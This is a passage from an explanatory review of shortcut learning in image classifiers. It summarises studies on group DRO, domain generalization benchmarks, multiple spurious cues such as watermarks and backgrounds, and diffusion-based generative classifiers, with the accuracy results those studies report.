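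Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, looked inside networks more directly. They multiplied the weight of each connection between two units by the value passing along it and recorded whether the result was unusually large. For each class, they built a profile of how often this happened at each connection, then compared the profiles of different classes using a standard distance between probability distributions.

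In InceptionV3, the average distance between the paths that different classes take through the network was 0.365 on ImageNet photographs but only 0.064 on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions. In a vision transformer, it fell from 0.121 to 0.034. Paths that were clearly different on photographs were therefore more similar on renditions, as one would expect if features broke down, but the measure does not identify any specific feature, such as an outline. The two averages also cover different sets of classes, and the method applies only to fully connected layers, so it provides little evidence about the convolutional layers that extract features from the pixels.

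### Training for the worst group

The effect of a training remedy can also reveal the cause of a failure. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so a group with few images has little influence. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is currently worst:

minimise over θ: max over g of (average loss on group g with parameters θ)

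Suppose one group contains 95% of the images and has an average loss of 0.1, and a second group contains the other 5% and has an average loss of 2. The ordinary objective is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.195, but the group DRO objective is 2, the higher of the two group losses. In practice, the algorithm gives more weight to groups with a high loss. It requires a group label for every training image, but not for new images.

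Sagawa and colleagues found that this change alone was not enough. The table gives worst-group accuracy on new images.

| Setting | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

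With standard settings, both methods fitted nearly every training image, so every group's training loss was close to zero and group DRO had nothing left to correct. A strong penalty or a short training run prevents this. The network then fits some images less accurately, and the objective determines which ones.

Izmailov and colleagues refitted the readouts of networks trained with and without group DRO to test whether it produces a better bird feature. On Waterbirds, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1% after ordinary training, but changed it only from 90.6% to 90.0% after group DRO. Across all their datasets, methods designed to help the worst group kept an advantage of at most 1 to 2 points once every network had a refitted readout. These methods therefore worked mostly by better weighting features that ordinary training had also produced. The networks were pretrained,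 so this may not hold for networks trained from scratch.

### When nobody has labelled the groups

Group labels are often unavailable, so many methods train on images from several sources, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, and look for features that work in all of them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight such methods on seven collections of images. They held out one source at a time for testing, tuned every method with the same effort and trained 45,900 networks in all.

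When the researchers chose settings using data from the training sources, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on the hidden sources. The best specialised method averaged 67.2%, and group DRO, which treated each source as a group, averaged 65.5%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average, regardless of how the researchers chose the settings. The researchers attribute ordinary training's strong results partly to larger networks, strong data augmentation and careful tuning, which some earlier comparisons had lacked.

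One exception to the average is invariant risk minimisation, which looks for a representation in which the same readout is best for every source. On digits whose colour was a shortcut, it scored 70.2%, compared with 58.5% for ordinary training, when the researchers chose the settings using labelled images from the test source. When they used the training sources instead, both methods scored about 52%. Invariant risk minimisation could reduce reliance on colour, but the researchers could not tell from performance on the training sources which settings would do so. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz observe that every such method assumes that something stays constant across sources, and that nobody can check this assumption in advance.

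### Several shortcuts at once

Most of these experiments give the network one known shortcut, whereas ordinary photographs can contain many. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found an unplanned shortcut in ImageNet, where many training pictures of the class "carton" carry a watermark in Chinese characters. When they put a similar watermark on every test image, a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, partly because it labelled other objects "carton". A large CLIP model's accuracy fell by 4.4 points. Carton pictures in CLIP-style web collections also have watermarks, so training on a larger collection does not necessarily remove the shortcut.

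"A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma" introduced UrbanCars, a dataset in which the task is to tell city cars from country cars. The background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car in 95% of training images. Methods that reduced reliance on one of these shortcuts often increased reliance on the other.

Alavi explains this with a linear model in which each cue adds to or subtracts from a total, and the answer is right if the total is positive. For example, the bird might contribute 3, the background 4 and a watermark 2.

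| Cues that conflict with the bird | Total before | Total after removing reliance on the watermark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background only | 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, right | 3 − 4 = −1, wrong |
| Background and watermark | 3 − 4 − 2 = −3, wrong | 3 − 4 = −1, wrong |

In the first row, the watermark had been offsetting the misleading background. A test that changes only the background would now show a larger drop, even though the network gives the background no more weight than before. In this model, removing a shortcut can harm some groups but never lowers worst-group accuracy.

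The bird images with watermarks showed the same pattern. Training on random backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Training on random watermarks lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with random backgrounds, 85.8% with random watermarks, and 98.2% when both cues varied. *MiMu* (2025), which studies transformers, suggests another interaction, in which a weak shortcut makes a model rely less on a strong one and leaves its performance in between.

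Testing shortcuts one at a time can also miss them when a network relies on several. Alavi trained networks on images with eight added cues and randomised one cue at a time. In three of five runs, randomising a cue changed too few labels for the test to detect any shortcut, because the other seven cues outweighed the altered one. Measuring the change in the network's score instead of its final label revealed all eight. A classifier that keeps its label when someone replaces the background may therefore still depend on the background.

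Deleting a cue may not stop a network from using it. In the stacked pictures, Kirichenko and colleagues could black out the digit, but a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so a blank square looks more like a 1, and the network could still base its answer on the empty half. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) reports more generally that image classifiers keep using visual cues after their removal. For UrbanCars, it compares each picture with a copy in which only the background differs or only the second object is missing.

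### Learning several rules

If the training images support several rules, one option is to learn more than one and ask a person which is intended. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) first trains several classifiers that all fit the labelled training images but give different answers on unlabelled images from the new source. Someone then labels a few of those unlabelled images, and the labels determine which classifier to use.

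In the stars and moons example, one classifier might use location and another shape. The first would classify a star in the top left quarter as a moon, and the second would classify it as a star, so a single label would be enough to choose between them. The paper reports that its method performed substantially better than earlier methods on datasets where many rules fit the training labels, and that the classifiers often used different meaningful features.

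When this method works, the network's design and the training images were sufficient for learning the intended feature, but ordinary training favoured another. The method requires a few labels from the new source, and at least one of its classifiers must learn the intended rule.

### Classifying with an image generator

Another remedy changes what the network has to learn. An ordinary classifier estimates the probability of a label given the image, so when the background is enough to predict the label, training does little to make the classifier learn about the bird. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) instead trained diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators, to model the image given its label.

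During training, the model receives a picture with random noise added, together with the picture's class, and learns to predict the noise. To classify a new image x, the researchers add noise ε to it, which gives a noisy image xₜ, and let the model predict the noise once for each possible class y. They repeat this with different noise and choose the class with the smallest average error:

answer = the y that minimises the average of ‖predicted noise(xₜ, y) − ε‖²

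If the model's average noise-prediction error is 0.21 when it receives the class "waterbird" and 0.24 when it receives "landbird", the image is classified as "waterbird". To predict noise well over the whole picture, the model has to learn what both birds and backgrounds look like.

The table compares this method with ordinary classifiers. The researchers trained all the networks from scratch and chose settings without using any knowledge of the shift.

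| Dataset | Familiar mix, ordinary | Familiar mix, generative | Shifted or worst group, ordinary | Shifted or worst group, generative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| Satellite images, later years | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 35.8% |

The diffusion model had 395 million parameters and the smallest ordinary network 26 million, but larger ordinary networks did no better. On a text task with equally large networks, the generative method raised worst-group accuracy from 35.7% to 61.4% but lowered average accuracy from 91.4% to 79.8%. During training on that task, examples that fit the shortcut soon had almost no further effect on the ordinary classifier, as in gradient starvation, while their effect on the generative one stayed roughly constant.

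These results fit the view that ordinary training from scratch leaves the intended feature poorly learned, but they do not establish it. The comparison included a version of readout refitting, which scored 31.6% on the worst Waterbirds group. But that version balanced only the classes, not the combinations of bird and background, so the shortcut still predicted the label. A refit on balanced groups would show how much of the ordinary network's failure came from its readout.

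The generative method must also process each image many times for every class, and Li, Kumar and Pathak say this currently takes too much computation to be practical. In simulations with simple linear versions of the generative and ordinary methods, the generative one barely used the shortcut when the intended feature varied little within a class. When the researchers made that feature four times as variable, the generative method did worse than the ordinary one on both familiar and shifted data.
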